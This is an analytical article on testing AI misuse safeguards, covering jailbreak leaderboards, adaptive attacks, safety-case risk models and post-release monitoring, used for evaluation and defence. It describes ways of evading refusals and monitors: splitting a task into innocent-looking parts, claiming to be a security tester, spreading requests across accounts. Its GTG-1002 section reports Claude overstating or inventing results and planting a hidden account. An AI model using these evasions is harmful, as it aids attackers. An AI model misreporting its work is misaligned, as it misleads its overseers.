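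The graders rarely made the opposite mistake. They wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers, so false alarms are unlikely to account for the large numbers for Grok and Gemini. Timm and colleagues argue that the successful attacks the graders missed don't change the ranking either, which is probably right given the size of the gap. But the hand-checked sample contained no successful attack on a Claude or GPT model, so nobody knows how often the graders would miss one.

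The study also doesn't measure how much a safeguard hinders legitimate users. All its requests were harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Claude Fable 5's service blocked every unmodified request in all five fields, but the model launched with a filter so broad that it stopped basic questions about biology. GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well against the jailbreaks, although its service let most of the chemical requests reach the model, which then refused them. A fair comparison would report how often each model refuses legitimate requests as well as how often it is jailbroken.

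Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. This is a fair objection, since the researchers checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct or would help an attacker. Still, an attack had to work on at least 54 of 72 requests in a field to count, so these were not isolated failures. Anthropic attributed its result to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, did not respond to a request for comment.

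FAR.AI had already tested safeguards for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models performed best. This doesn't mean it favoured them, because all four models faced the same attacks. But the two companies have had a chance to fix the kinds of weakness FAR.AI is good at finding, so their models may do better on its test than against an equally skilled attacker they haven't worked with.

### A minimum that every model should meet

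Timm and colleagues turned their test into a standard, the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under it, nobody should be able to reliably get dangerous help in the five fields by using the listed techniques or easily found combinations of them. The researchers chose attacks that other companies already defend against in their own products, so a developer that falls short can't blame the state of the science.

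One recommendation is to use several layers of defence, so that an attack that gets past one may fail at the next. A developer can check requests and answers with separate filters, monitor the model's reasoning, and use probes on its internal calculations. The developer should also train the model so that users can't override its rules, and test combinations of known attacks as well as single ones.

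The standard is deliberately low, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks that the standard doesn't cover. Any model that fails is easier to break than it needs to be. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require models to meet the standard when they buy them. This would be reasonable, but buyers should also ask about false refusals, because the easiest way to pass is to block too much.

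### What finding nothing proves

The random search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,000 attempts. To see how much this proves, suppose that a fraction *p* of all possible combinations would work. The chance that 1,000 random attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before such a run of failures became less than 5% likely:

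(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

The "rule of three" is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* attempts without a success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Since 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, the test is compatible with any number of universal jailbreaks from zero to about 300,000. The graders' misses raise that upper bound further.

No affordable amount of random testing can show that a system has no universal jailbreak, because more testing lowers the bound slowly. Lowering it to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts without a success. The researchers' figures for Grok and Gemini imply that each random attack costs roughly $4 to $5, so testing one model this way would cost over a million dollars and could still leave a thousand working combinations undetected.

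The bound of 0.3% also applies only to someone who picks combinations at random, as FAR.AI's program did. Real attackers choose the ones they expect to work. Universal jailbreaks made up 6.3% of the random attacks against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those the expert chose. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The expert didn't tailor the attacks to either model. The 500 expert attacks on Claude and GPT also all failed, but by the rule of three as many as 0.6% of such attacks could still work.

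### Attackers who learn from each attempt

FAR.AI fixed all its attacks in advance. Some included a follow-up message, but it was the same whatever the model had answered. A real attacker can change his approach after each refusal, which can make the number of combinations almost irrelevant. For example, someone guessing a four-digit lock code at random has 10,000 codes to try, but if the lock clicks whenever one digit is right, he can find the code one digit at a time in at most 40 tries. A safeguard that reacts differently to a near miss than to a hopeless attempt gives an attacker the same kind of help.

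Timm and colleagues left such methods out of their first edition because they cost much more to run against each model. They acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The test therefore leaves out the attacks most likely to succeed against the two models that passed it.

Participants in Anthropic's bounty made 569,000 attempts on an earlier version of its classifiers, and none found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

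Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on 15 closed models. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Cisco's researchers first sent about 30,000 single requests, then held more than 1,400 conversations in which they adapted to the model's answers. The success rate rose from about 18% to 73% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from a few per cent to nearly 25% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from a few per cent to between 11% and 16% against Anthropic's Claude models. These figures are shares of successful attacks, so they can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks.

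In Cisco's tests, Amazon's three Nova models resisted conversational attacks better than single requests, so conversations don't always work better for an attacker. One of the three, Nova 2 Lite, had the lowest attack success rate of any tested model in conversation, at about 8%. An attacker can use whichever approach works, so a developer should judge a model by the worse of its two results. A buyer who looked only at single requests would also rank the models in the wrong order.

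### How long it takes to break a safeguard

Testers can measure how much work it takes to break a safeguard, even though they can rarely show that it is unbreakable. Anthropic has published such figures for four successive versions of its classifiers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the four |
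| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the one |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 in the bounty | 33 hours on average for the five |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the one |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust of the four because it had the fewest high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, but the evidence for this is thin. If the final system had been no better than the last-generation system, participants would have been expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it had been no better than the exchange classifier, the chance of finding one or none would have been about 50%. The final system is probably stronger than the last-generation system, but the data are too limited to show whether it is stronger than the other two.

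The rule of three also applies to hours. Participants found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions in 1,736 hours, so the true average could still be one for every 580 hours of similar work. That is about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person, or a week and a half for ten people. This would deter an impatient amateur, but not a government or a well-funded group.

In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute compared the effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart. Its experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second. This is a large improvement, measured by testers independent of the developers. But seven hours is only about one working day, and by the time of the report the institute had managed to break every system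 it had tested.

*Британский институт безопасности выявил серьёзные уязвимости в модели OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, a second-hand account on the Russian media platform МирТесен, reports that the institute has also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that resisted all of FAR.AI's attacks. The claim needs confirmation, but it would be unsurprising if true, since skilled people who adapt to a model can find weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks misses.

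Hours are easier to interpret than counts of jailbreaks, but they depend on who is doing the work. An expert may achieve more in ten hours than a beginner does in a hundred. The figures may also be inexact, because Anthropic's participants reported their own development times and the 1,736 hours is estimated from records of when people used the system. They measure only how long it takes to discover a jailbreak, and once someone posts it online, others can copy it in minutes.

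### Why results expire

A safeguard test applies to one version of a system at one time. A new model can resist attacks better in one field and worse in another. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none of them worked on Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

A single setting can change the result of a safeguard test. Cisco found that turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, which was off by default, cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 88% to roughly half that. A company that tested the model with reasoning on would have reported a much safer product than the one many people were using.

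Developers also adjust safeguards between model releases, often to reduce false refusals. After Anthropic narrowed its biology filter for Claude Fable 5, a test of the old filter was no longer good evidence about the new one, and only a new test could show whether the change was harmless.

A test result can become outdated even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers learn new methods. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to consider how soon they would hear about a new jailbreak compared with the public, and how quickly they could fix it. A developer that hears first may be able to fix the jailbreak before many people use it, unless the model is open.

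FAR.AI has promised to update its leaderboard as new models appear, but no later edition seems to be available. All four companies have since released newer models. The security company Gray Swan has included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon in its own tracker, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weaken under sustained pressure.

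A developer can afford to run automated attacks on every new version, and these will catch a safeguard that has stopped working against known techniques. But it still needs people to find new techniques. Repeating the 1,736 hours of work on Anthropic's final system would take ten people more than four weeks, and they would have to do it again after the next major change.

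## Turning test results into a release decision

Suppose a red team needed 30 hours, on average, to find a jailbreak. Whether that is enough protection depends on who wants to misuse the model, how long they would keep trying and what they could do if they succeeded. Most guidance leaves this judgement to the developer. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks companies to assess the residual risk and record why it is within their tolerance, but it doesn't explain how to convert hours into a level of risk.

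### The UK institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, break the judgement into five steps.

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions. A company can start from its usage policy and turn "users may not carry out cyber attacks" into "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyber attacks".
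2. List the planned safeguards. Some stop people with access from getting harmful answers, some keep attackers from getting access at all, and some keep the others working over time.
3. Collect evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, from red-teaming, fixed sets of test requests or automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of this evidence or assess what the developer gathered.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
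5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them. Show this justification to outsiders who can criticise it, and possibly publish a redacted version.

A vague requirement in step 1 makes step 5 almost impossible. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious use of the model. But according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published with the model, some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and the aim is to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" finding them. Nobody can check a test result against this aim, because "considerable" doesn't specify an amount. A requirement that a novice should need at least three months to find one would be testable.

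### From red-team hours to a level of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how an imaginary developer could turn test results into a release decision. Three of the six researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which presented the work in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

The developer's main claim is that the safeguarded model does not raise the expected harm from one class of misuse above a threshold, T, which could be a number of deaths or an amount of damage per year. Three smaller claims support it. The first is that the model can add that much risk only by helping novices along one known route. The second is that the safeguards, together with the developer's response to new attacks, keep the risk on that route below T. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place. A novice here is someone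 with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Novices count as making an attempt only if they spend more than two weeks on it.

To test the safeguards, experts write a set of requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Each red-teamer tries to get them answered, and the developer plots the number of answers against the time spent. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get the whole set answered in an afternoon, but a real attacker can use only a few answers a day and may find the jailbreak patched by the next day. The developer therefore patches known jailbreaks during the test, after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

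The result is an estimate of how much time the safeguards add to an attacker's project. Let *p*_pre(*t*) be the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds with the unprotected model, *Q* the number of requests that person makes per day, and *E*(*r*) the extra time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards. The chance of success with the safeguards, *p*_post, then follows from

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*).

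The attacker can still reach the same chance of success, but later. Suppose a novice makes four requests a day to the unprotected model for 50 days and has a 2% chance of success by the end. If the red team's results imply that the same 200 requests would take 70 extra days on the protected model, the novice reaches that 2% on day 120.

Many people would have given up by then. Experts estimate how long attackers are willing to keep going, *f*(*t*), how many attempts there are per year, *a*, and the damage from each success, *D*. The yearly risk is

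*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates this once for the safeguarded model and once for a world without the model, and the difference is the risk the release adds. In the example, suppose 30 of every 100 attackers would persist for 50 days but only five would persist for 120 days, and nobody succeeds sooner. The safeguards cut expected successes from 0.6 to 0.1 per 100 attackers, even though they only delay attackers who keep going.

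### Updating the estimate after release

A model that passes on release day can become dangerous when someone posts a jailbreak online. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep testing after release, sometimes for months, searching social media and buying jailbreaks on black markets as an attacker would. If the estimate is on course to reach T, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

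To check whether a month is fast enough, the researchers simulated a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless overnight. The risk rose quickly but took three months to exceed the threshold, so a month would have been fast enough. Both periods are illustrative, because the researchers call the month arbitrary and the three months depend on the numbers they put into the simulation.

A month can be enough because a novice may need months to finish a project. It would be too slow for harms that happen quickly, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open question. This is a problem for a model like Astra, because an intruder who already has access to a company's network could use a new exploit the same day. Hacking also has many routes to harm, so it is hard to write a set of requests that covers them. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing with tasks that are unusually easy or close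 to legitimate work, reasoning that attackers who can't get help with those probably can't get it with the rest.

### An invented example

The calculation is easier to examine with only three inputs. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt a harmful project, that the model would raise each one's chance of success by 0.9 percentage points (from 1% to 1.9%), and that 10% of them get past the safeguards. The model then adds

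100 × 0.009 × 0.10 = 0.09 successes a year,

or about one every eleven years. With no safeguards it would add 0.9, or about one every thirteen months. If half the attackers get past, it adds 0.45, about one every two years.

The calculation multiplies three inputs, so doubling any of them doubles the answer, and the least certain input adds the most uncertainty to the result. The table changes one input at a time and holds the other two fixed. The ranges for attempts and for the share getting past are guesses. The range for the model's help comes from multiplying the 1% starting chance by 0.69 to 2.35, the interval that Hong and colleagues found for the core laboratory tasks in their trial.

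| Input | Where an estimate comes from | Plausible range | Successes added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement, since nobody counts people who tried and gave up | 10 to 1,000 | 0.009 to 0.9 |
| Rise in each attacker's chance | Uplift trials, mostly of older models | −0.31 to 1.35 points | −0.03 to 0.14 |
| Share who get past the safeguards | Red-teaming, plus a guess about attackers' persistence | 1% to 100% | 0.009 to 0.9 |

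The trial can't establish that the model helps at all, but this uncertainty affects the answer less than uncertainty about the other two inputs. The number of attempts is probably the least known, and the developer can do little to measure it. Safeguards are meant to control the share of people who get past them, but that share can change suddenly. If a public jailbreak let everyone through for one month before the developer fixed it, the total for that year would be about 0.16 instead of 0.09. If the developer never fixed it, the total would be 0.9 a year.

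### Does the red team resemble the attackers?

Clymer and colleagues require red-teamers to be, on average, more skilled than novice attackers and at least as well equipped. They would hire contractors with a record of defeating safeguards, pay them a bonus for success, drop those who do much worse than the others and make sure none of them owns shares in the developer. The test also favours the red team by letting its members start with the easiest requests and find out at once how good each answer was.

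This is a reasonable premise for lone novices, but it doesn't extend to a well-funded group, which the safety case excludes by definition. A developer whose model could help such a group needs a separate argument. The red team also can't do anything illegal, such as buying a stolen identity, so experts have to estimate how much such steps would have helped. "Expert assessment" is the only evidence listed for several claims, including the claim that the test requests are representative.

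### Do banned users come back?

Counting every banned user as stopped understates the risk if some return on new accounts. In the invented example, suppose the 90% who fail at first open new accounts and try twice more, with the same 10% chance each time. The share who get past the safeguards rises to 27% (1 − 0.9³), and the model adds 0.24 successes a year.

The safety case avoids this mistake by treating a ban as a delay. During the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score instead of banning them. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. An attacker who needs 200 answers and loses an account after every five needs 40 accounts. Getting them takes 40 days at a day each, which is more than many people would spend, but only one working week at an hour each. How well bans protect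 a model therefore depends on the identity checks for new accounts, and a developer that requires only an email address should assume that bans provide almost no protection.

### Do attackers move to a weaker model?

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their risk model, "some of which are false". One is that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, and only spend longer on them. Under this assumption, a novice keeps trying to jailbreak the AI model for months even when another tool would be quicker. If the safeguards are strong enough, attackers' calculated chance of success can even fall below what it would be if the AI model didn't exist. A developer should at least assume that attackers take whichever route, with or without the AI model, gives them the better chance of success.

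The availability of other models considerably changes the estimate of how much risk a release adds. Suppose, in the invented example, that a weaker model with no safeguards is freely available and raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.6 percentage points. Without the new model, all 100 attackers use the weaker one, and AI adds 0.6 successes a year. With the new model and its safeguards, ten attackers get the full 0.9-point increase and the other 90 fall back on the weaker model, so AI adds 0.63 successes a year, 0.03 more than without the release.

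The release then adds only 0.03 successes a year, a third of the original estimate. But the safeguards also prevent fewer successes, 0.27 a year compared with 0.81 if blocked attackers had no alternative.

### Has anyone agreed on a tolerable level?

The safety case needs a value for T, and Clymer and colleagues leave that choice to the developer. They suggest translating the qualitative levels in a company's safety framework into numbers, so that a safeguarded model poses no more risk than an unprotected model at some lower level of ability. This works only if the risk at that lower level was acceptable.

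The U.S. AI Safety Institute also lets each organisation set its own tolerance, though it notes that legal duties may shape it. The tolerance can change when the expected benefits grow, so a company could accept more risk from a more useful model. That is defensible, since society accepts some deaths from cars, but people can vote on speed limits and have had no comparable say on whether a better AI model justifies 0.09 extra successes a year. If each success killed 1,000 people, that would be 90 expected deaths a year. The premise about tolerance is the weakest of the four, and better testing can't strengthen it.

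### False precision

An answer such as 0.09 can mislead because it looks like a measurement, even though two of its inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and warn against relying on a result that changes a lot with the details.

An uncertain risk model is still generally better than none. A company that releases an AI model has already judged the risk to be low enough. If it doesn't write down the estimates behind that judgment, they are just as uncertain, and nobody can tell which ones to dispute.

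One way to limit the false precision is to work backwards from the risk the developer will accept. If that is 0.1 extra successes a year, the safeguards have to stop about 89% of attackers with 100 attempts and about 98% with 500. The red team can then judge whether its results show that the safeguards meet either threshold, which is easier than defending a single estimate. If they would pass at 89% and fail at 98%, the decision depends on the number of attempts, and more red-teaming won't settle it.

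### How large a margin of safety?

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends a margin of safety for this kind of uncertainty but does not say how large it should be. In the invented example, a company that tolerates 0.45 successes a year and estimates 0.09 has a fivefold margin. If half the attackers got past the safeguards instead of a tenth, the estimate would rise to 0.45, which is still within the limit. If the number of attempts also doubled that year, it would rise to 0.9, which is over the limit.

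A developer can apply the margin once, at the end, or build caution into every input, as Clymer and colleagues do. The inputs are multiplied together, so doubling all three raises the estimate from 0.09 to 0.72, nearly as high as the original estimate for a model with no safeguards. Clymer and colleagues themselves warn that overly conservative tests risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for nothing. A single margin at the end is easier for an outsider to see and question, provided the inputs are best guesses.

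If the estimate plus the margin is too high, the institute suggests adding safeguards, taking more time to get a better estimate or limiting the release. Unlike the other two options, limiting the release reduces the risk even if attackers can jailbreak the model. If vetting lets in only five of the 100 attackers, the model adds at most 0.045 successes a year, even if all five have a working jailbreak. The company can also learn from how the first customers use the model before it lets in more.

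### What OpenAI offers as grounds for release

Astra's system card contains material for the first four of the UK institute's steps. OpenAI names three catastrophic scenarios for hacking, including an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. It describes its layers of safeguards, reports the tests and promises to keep testing.

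One part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming used about 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one chip running for 23 years. It found new jailbreaks that got the system to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private companies also attacked the system. They received feedback on which layer had blocked their attacks, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

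These figures measure how hard OpenAI looked, not how long an attacker would need. Other results in the card are just as hard to convert into risk. SecureBio found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests that they should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attackers who get through could be much lower or higher than 17%, depending on how many answers they need and how often they can retry. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 20 such requests, and each try has an independent 17.1% chance of working. With one try per request, the chance of getting all 20 answers is practically zero. With ten tries it is about 4%, and with twenty it is 62%. Real tries aren't independent, and OpenAI may ban the account long before the attacker finishes, but the same refusal rate is compatible with very different risks, which is why the safety case measures time.

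For biology, OpenAI does consider how much time and effort an attacker would need. It is less worried about a single harmful answer, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". This reasoning shares the idea behind Clymer and colleagues' formula, but OpenAI does not quantify the time or effort.

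For the fifth step, an internal advisory group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Both drew on an internal Safeguards Report, which the card's section on safeguards publicly summarises. OpenAI withholds the rest partly because it could help attackers. That reason is legitimate, but outsiders therefore can't check the decision against the evidence leadership had.

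### Anthropic's comparison with an earlier model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, opens with an argument based on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5. Anthropic had judged Fable 5's alignment risk (the danger that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions) to be very low, and it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, also says that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier.

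A comparison like this takes little work and is often sensible. If a stronger model is already available with the same protections, a weaker one is unlikely to add much risk, and the company doesn't have to estimate how many attackers there are. But for misuse, "overall" capability is too broad a measure. The new model must be no better at the dangerous task, or its safeguards for that task must be at least as strong. Fable 5 hands the biology questions it blocks to Opus 5, so whether Opus 5 is safe in biology depends on Opus 5's own capabilities and safeguards, not on Fable 5's strict filter.

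Anthropic makes its case in system cards and in a longer, partly redacted report on the catastrophic risks from its AI systems. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the release of Opus 4.6 but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and wouldn't reliably reach the right answer for Opus 5. This is one observer's opinion, and it doesn't show that the eventual decision was wrong. But clearing one model by comparing it with another lets errors spread. If Anthropic underestimated the risk from Fable 5, it probably underestimated the risk from Opus 5 too, and it will repeat the mistake with any later model it clears by comparison with either.

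## Watching for misuse after release

A release decision depends on guesses about how many people will try to misuse a model and how many will get past its safeguards. Developers use monitoring to find out whether they guessed wrong. Monitoring also lets them stop attackers who get past the safeguards, if someone notices in time.

### From a flag to a repaired safeguard

Suppose a customer asks a model to find a way into a company's payroll system, claiming the company hired him to test its security, and the model helps him. A classifier flags the exchange. Software then gathers the customer's other flags and his payment and log-in records, and ranks the account by how worrying they are together. A reviewer reads the conversations and decides whether he is really a tester. If not, the developer closes the account, looks for other accounts he may own, and warns the company and perhaps the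 police. Engineers then adjust the safeguard so that it stops the same trick.

| Stage | People | Data and systems |
|---|---|---|
| Flag exchanges | Engineers who maintain the classifiers | A classifier that reads every exchange |
| Group flags by account | Data analysts | Stored flags, payment and log-in records, and software that links related accounts |
| Review | Trained reviewers, plus specialists in weapons or hacking | Full conversations, with strict limits on who can open them |
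| Act on the account | Enforcement staff, and someone to hear appeals | Tools to restrict or close accounts |
| Report | Investigators and lawyers | Preserved evidence, and contacts among victims, authorities and other developers |
| Repair | Engineers and red-teamers | Examples of the attack, and legitimate requests to test for new false refusals |

Review is probably the hardest stage to staff, because someone who can recognise a scam email can't necessarily tell whether a question about a solvent concerns paint or a nerve agent.

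In March 2026, NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) as AI 800-4. The study collects problems reported in 87 papers and at three workshops with more than 250 participants. Workshop participants complained of high costs, a shortage of qualified staff and a lack of agreed standards. Some didn't know what their organisation should do after detecting something odd. Others thought that many organisations weren't checking for breaches of their terms of service at all. The team worked from notes of anonymous remarks, so the study is a good guide to which problems people raise, but not to how common they are.

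### Half a million flags a day

Serious misuse is so rare that nearly all flags are false alarms, even with a good classifier. Suppose a developer handles one billion exchanges a day and its classifier flags 0.05% of them, or 500,000. Suppose also that 100 of the billion are real attempts at serious misuse, and that the classifier catches 95 of those. The genuine share of the flags is then

95 / 500,000 = 0.00019,

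or about one in 5,300.

This classifier catches 95% of real attempts and wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in 2,000, which is excellent by most standards. But there are about ten million harmless exchanges for every real attempt, so it raises about 5,000 false alarms for each one.

Having people review every flag, at three minutes each, would take 25,000 hours a day, or more than 3,000 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Each reviewer would read 160 flags a day and see a real attempt about once every 33 working days. After dismissing 5,000 false alarms in a row, a reviewer may well dismiss the next flag even if it is real.

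A developer can put a second automated check between the classifier and the reviewers. Suppose a slower, more careful model rereads the flagged exchanges and passes on 90% of the real attempts but only 1% of the false alarms. The reviewers then get about 5,000 false alarms and 85 real attempts, so one in 60 is genuine. Just over 100 people could spend ten minutes on each. But the second check misses about ten real attempts, on top of the five that the classifier missed. The 1% is optimistic, because the second model sees only harmless exchanges that the classifier has already misclassified, alongside the real attempts.

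### Judging accounts instead of exchanges

Several strange questions from the same person in a day may be much stronger evidence of misuse than one. Suppose the billion exchanges come from 50 million accounts that send 20 each. If false alarms fell at random, only about seven innocent accounts a day would be flagged three or more times. An attacker who made ten harmful requests would almost certainly be flagged that often.

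False alarms are not spread randomly across accounts, however. A toxicologist or a penetration tester may trigger the classifier all day. If one account in 10,000 belongs to such a user, 5,000 innocent accounts will pass the three-flag threshold every day. If ten attackers made the 100 real attempts, about one in 500 of the accounts under review will belong to an attacker. That rate is ten times better than reviewers would get by reading flags one by one, but the remaining innocent accounts are the ones that look most like attackers' accounts.

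An attacker can also avoid the three-flag rule by opening ten accounts and sending one request from each. The developer can try to link the accounts through a shared payment card or network address, but thousands of students at one university may share an address. A more careful attacker divides the work into parts that are harmless on their own, so that no single exchange would justify a flag. The attacker can also give some of the parts to another company's model, so that neither company sees all of them.

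Developers could share information about such people. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes this ongoing sharing among companies, researchers and governments from formal incident reports to an authority. Sharing is more useful than formal reports for catching someone who is still moving between providers. But Rao and colleagues cite research warning that activity logs can contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent.

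### How Anthropic found GTG-1002

In September 2025, hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the operation, which Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

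The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences. This got them past Claude's training to refuse and, for a while, Anthropic's monitoring.

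The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic doesn't specify which signal raised the alarm, but it describes traffic that no person could have produced by hand. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Far more data went into Claude than text came out, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude was sorting through stolen files rather than explaining things to someone. A reviewer who read one exchange at a time would probably have missed these patterns.

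Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Ten days was a long time compared with the pace of the campaign. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and break in, with two to ten minutes of human attention.

Banning the accounts did not necessarily end the group's access to its victims' networks. During one database theft, Claude created a hidden user account that the group could use to get back in, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams. Monitoring of this kind limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out how long it went unnoticed.

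Anthropic's claim that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work met with scepticism. The security researcher Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* says that Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs. Without logs, nobody outside Anthropic can check the percentage. Anthropic admits that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

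The complaint about indicators of compromise matters more for judging Anthropic's monitoring. These are traces, such as network addresses or file names, that let other organisations search their own systems for the same intruder. Anthropic published none. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that defenders therefore couldn't find out whether they had also been victims. Anthropic could warn the targets it knew about, but not any it had missed. A consultant quoted in The Stack summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". The hackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, which leave fewer distinctive traces than custom software, but the addresses of the machines they used would still have helped defenders.

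The attribution is also hard to verify. MITRE's widely used catalogue of attacks lists GTG-1002 as a "likely China nexus" actor, but the entry closely follows Anthropic's account and doesn't seem to be independent confirmation.

Anthropic afterwards improved its hacking classifiers and began building prototypes of systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It later studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from the rest in how well they coordinate the work, not in their technical skill. It updated its classifiers and probes to look for the behaviour it had found. If Anthropic is right, detecting misuse will depend increasingly on the pattern of activity across an account rather than the text of any one request.

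### Conversations the developer can't keep

Investigators can't reconstruct a campaign made of innocent-looking tasks without the exchanges that no classifier flagged. This is a strong reason to keep every exchange, but many customers have good reasons to object. A hospital's requests may contain patients' records, a law firm's may contain its clients' secrets, and stored conversations are valuable to thieves. In the example with a billion exchanges, 499,905 of the 500,000 flags each day come from people who did nothing wrong, and the developer's staff may still read their conversations.

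Developers can compromise by keeping less, but each reduction costs them part of the process.

| What the developer keeps | What it can still do | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations, for a fixed time | Every stage, until the time runs out | Evidence about slow projects |
| Flagged exchanges only | Review each flag | The innocent-looking steps around it |
| A note that a flag occurred, without the text | Count flags per account | The means to tell a toxicologist from a poisoner |
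| Nothing | Block an exchange as it happens | Grouping, review and evidence |

Investigators can't recover a deleted conversation by repeating the request, because a model may answer differently each time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this among the obstacles to forensic work raised at a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that participants also saw a conflict between preserving prompts, answers and records of tool use as evidence and protecting the sensitive information in them.

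OpenAI requires vetted security customers to negotiate separately for zero data retention. This is a sensible default for high-risk uses, because these customers face fewer safeguards and records of their activity therefore matter more. Anthropic doesn't say how long it had kept GTG-1002's conversations before it noticed the group. It summarised what each of the 832 banned accounts had done, so it evidently keeps some record of misuse, though perhaps not the conversations themselves.

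Software such as Anthropic's Clio can summarise conversations without showing staff who said what. Rao and colleagues note that Clio's designers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, and that Clio can't determine for certain what a user intends. Such summaries can reveal that many people have started asking about a new kind of fraud, but they are much less useful for finding one person because they are designed to hide individuals.

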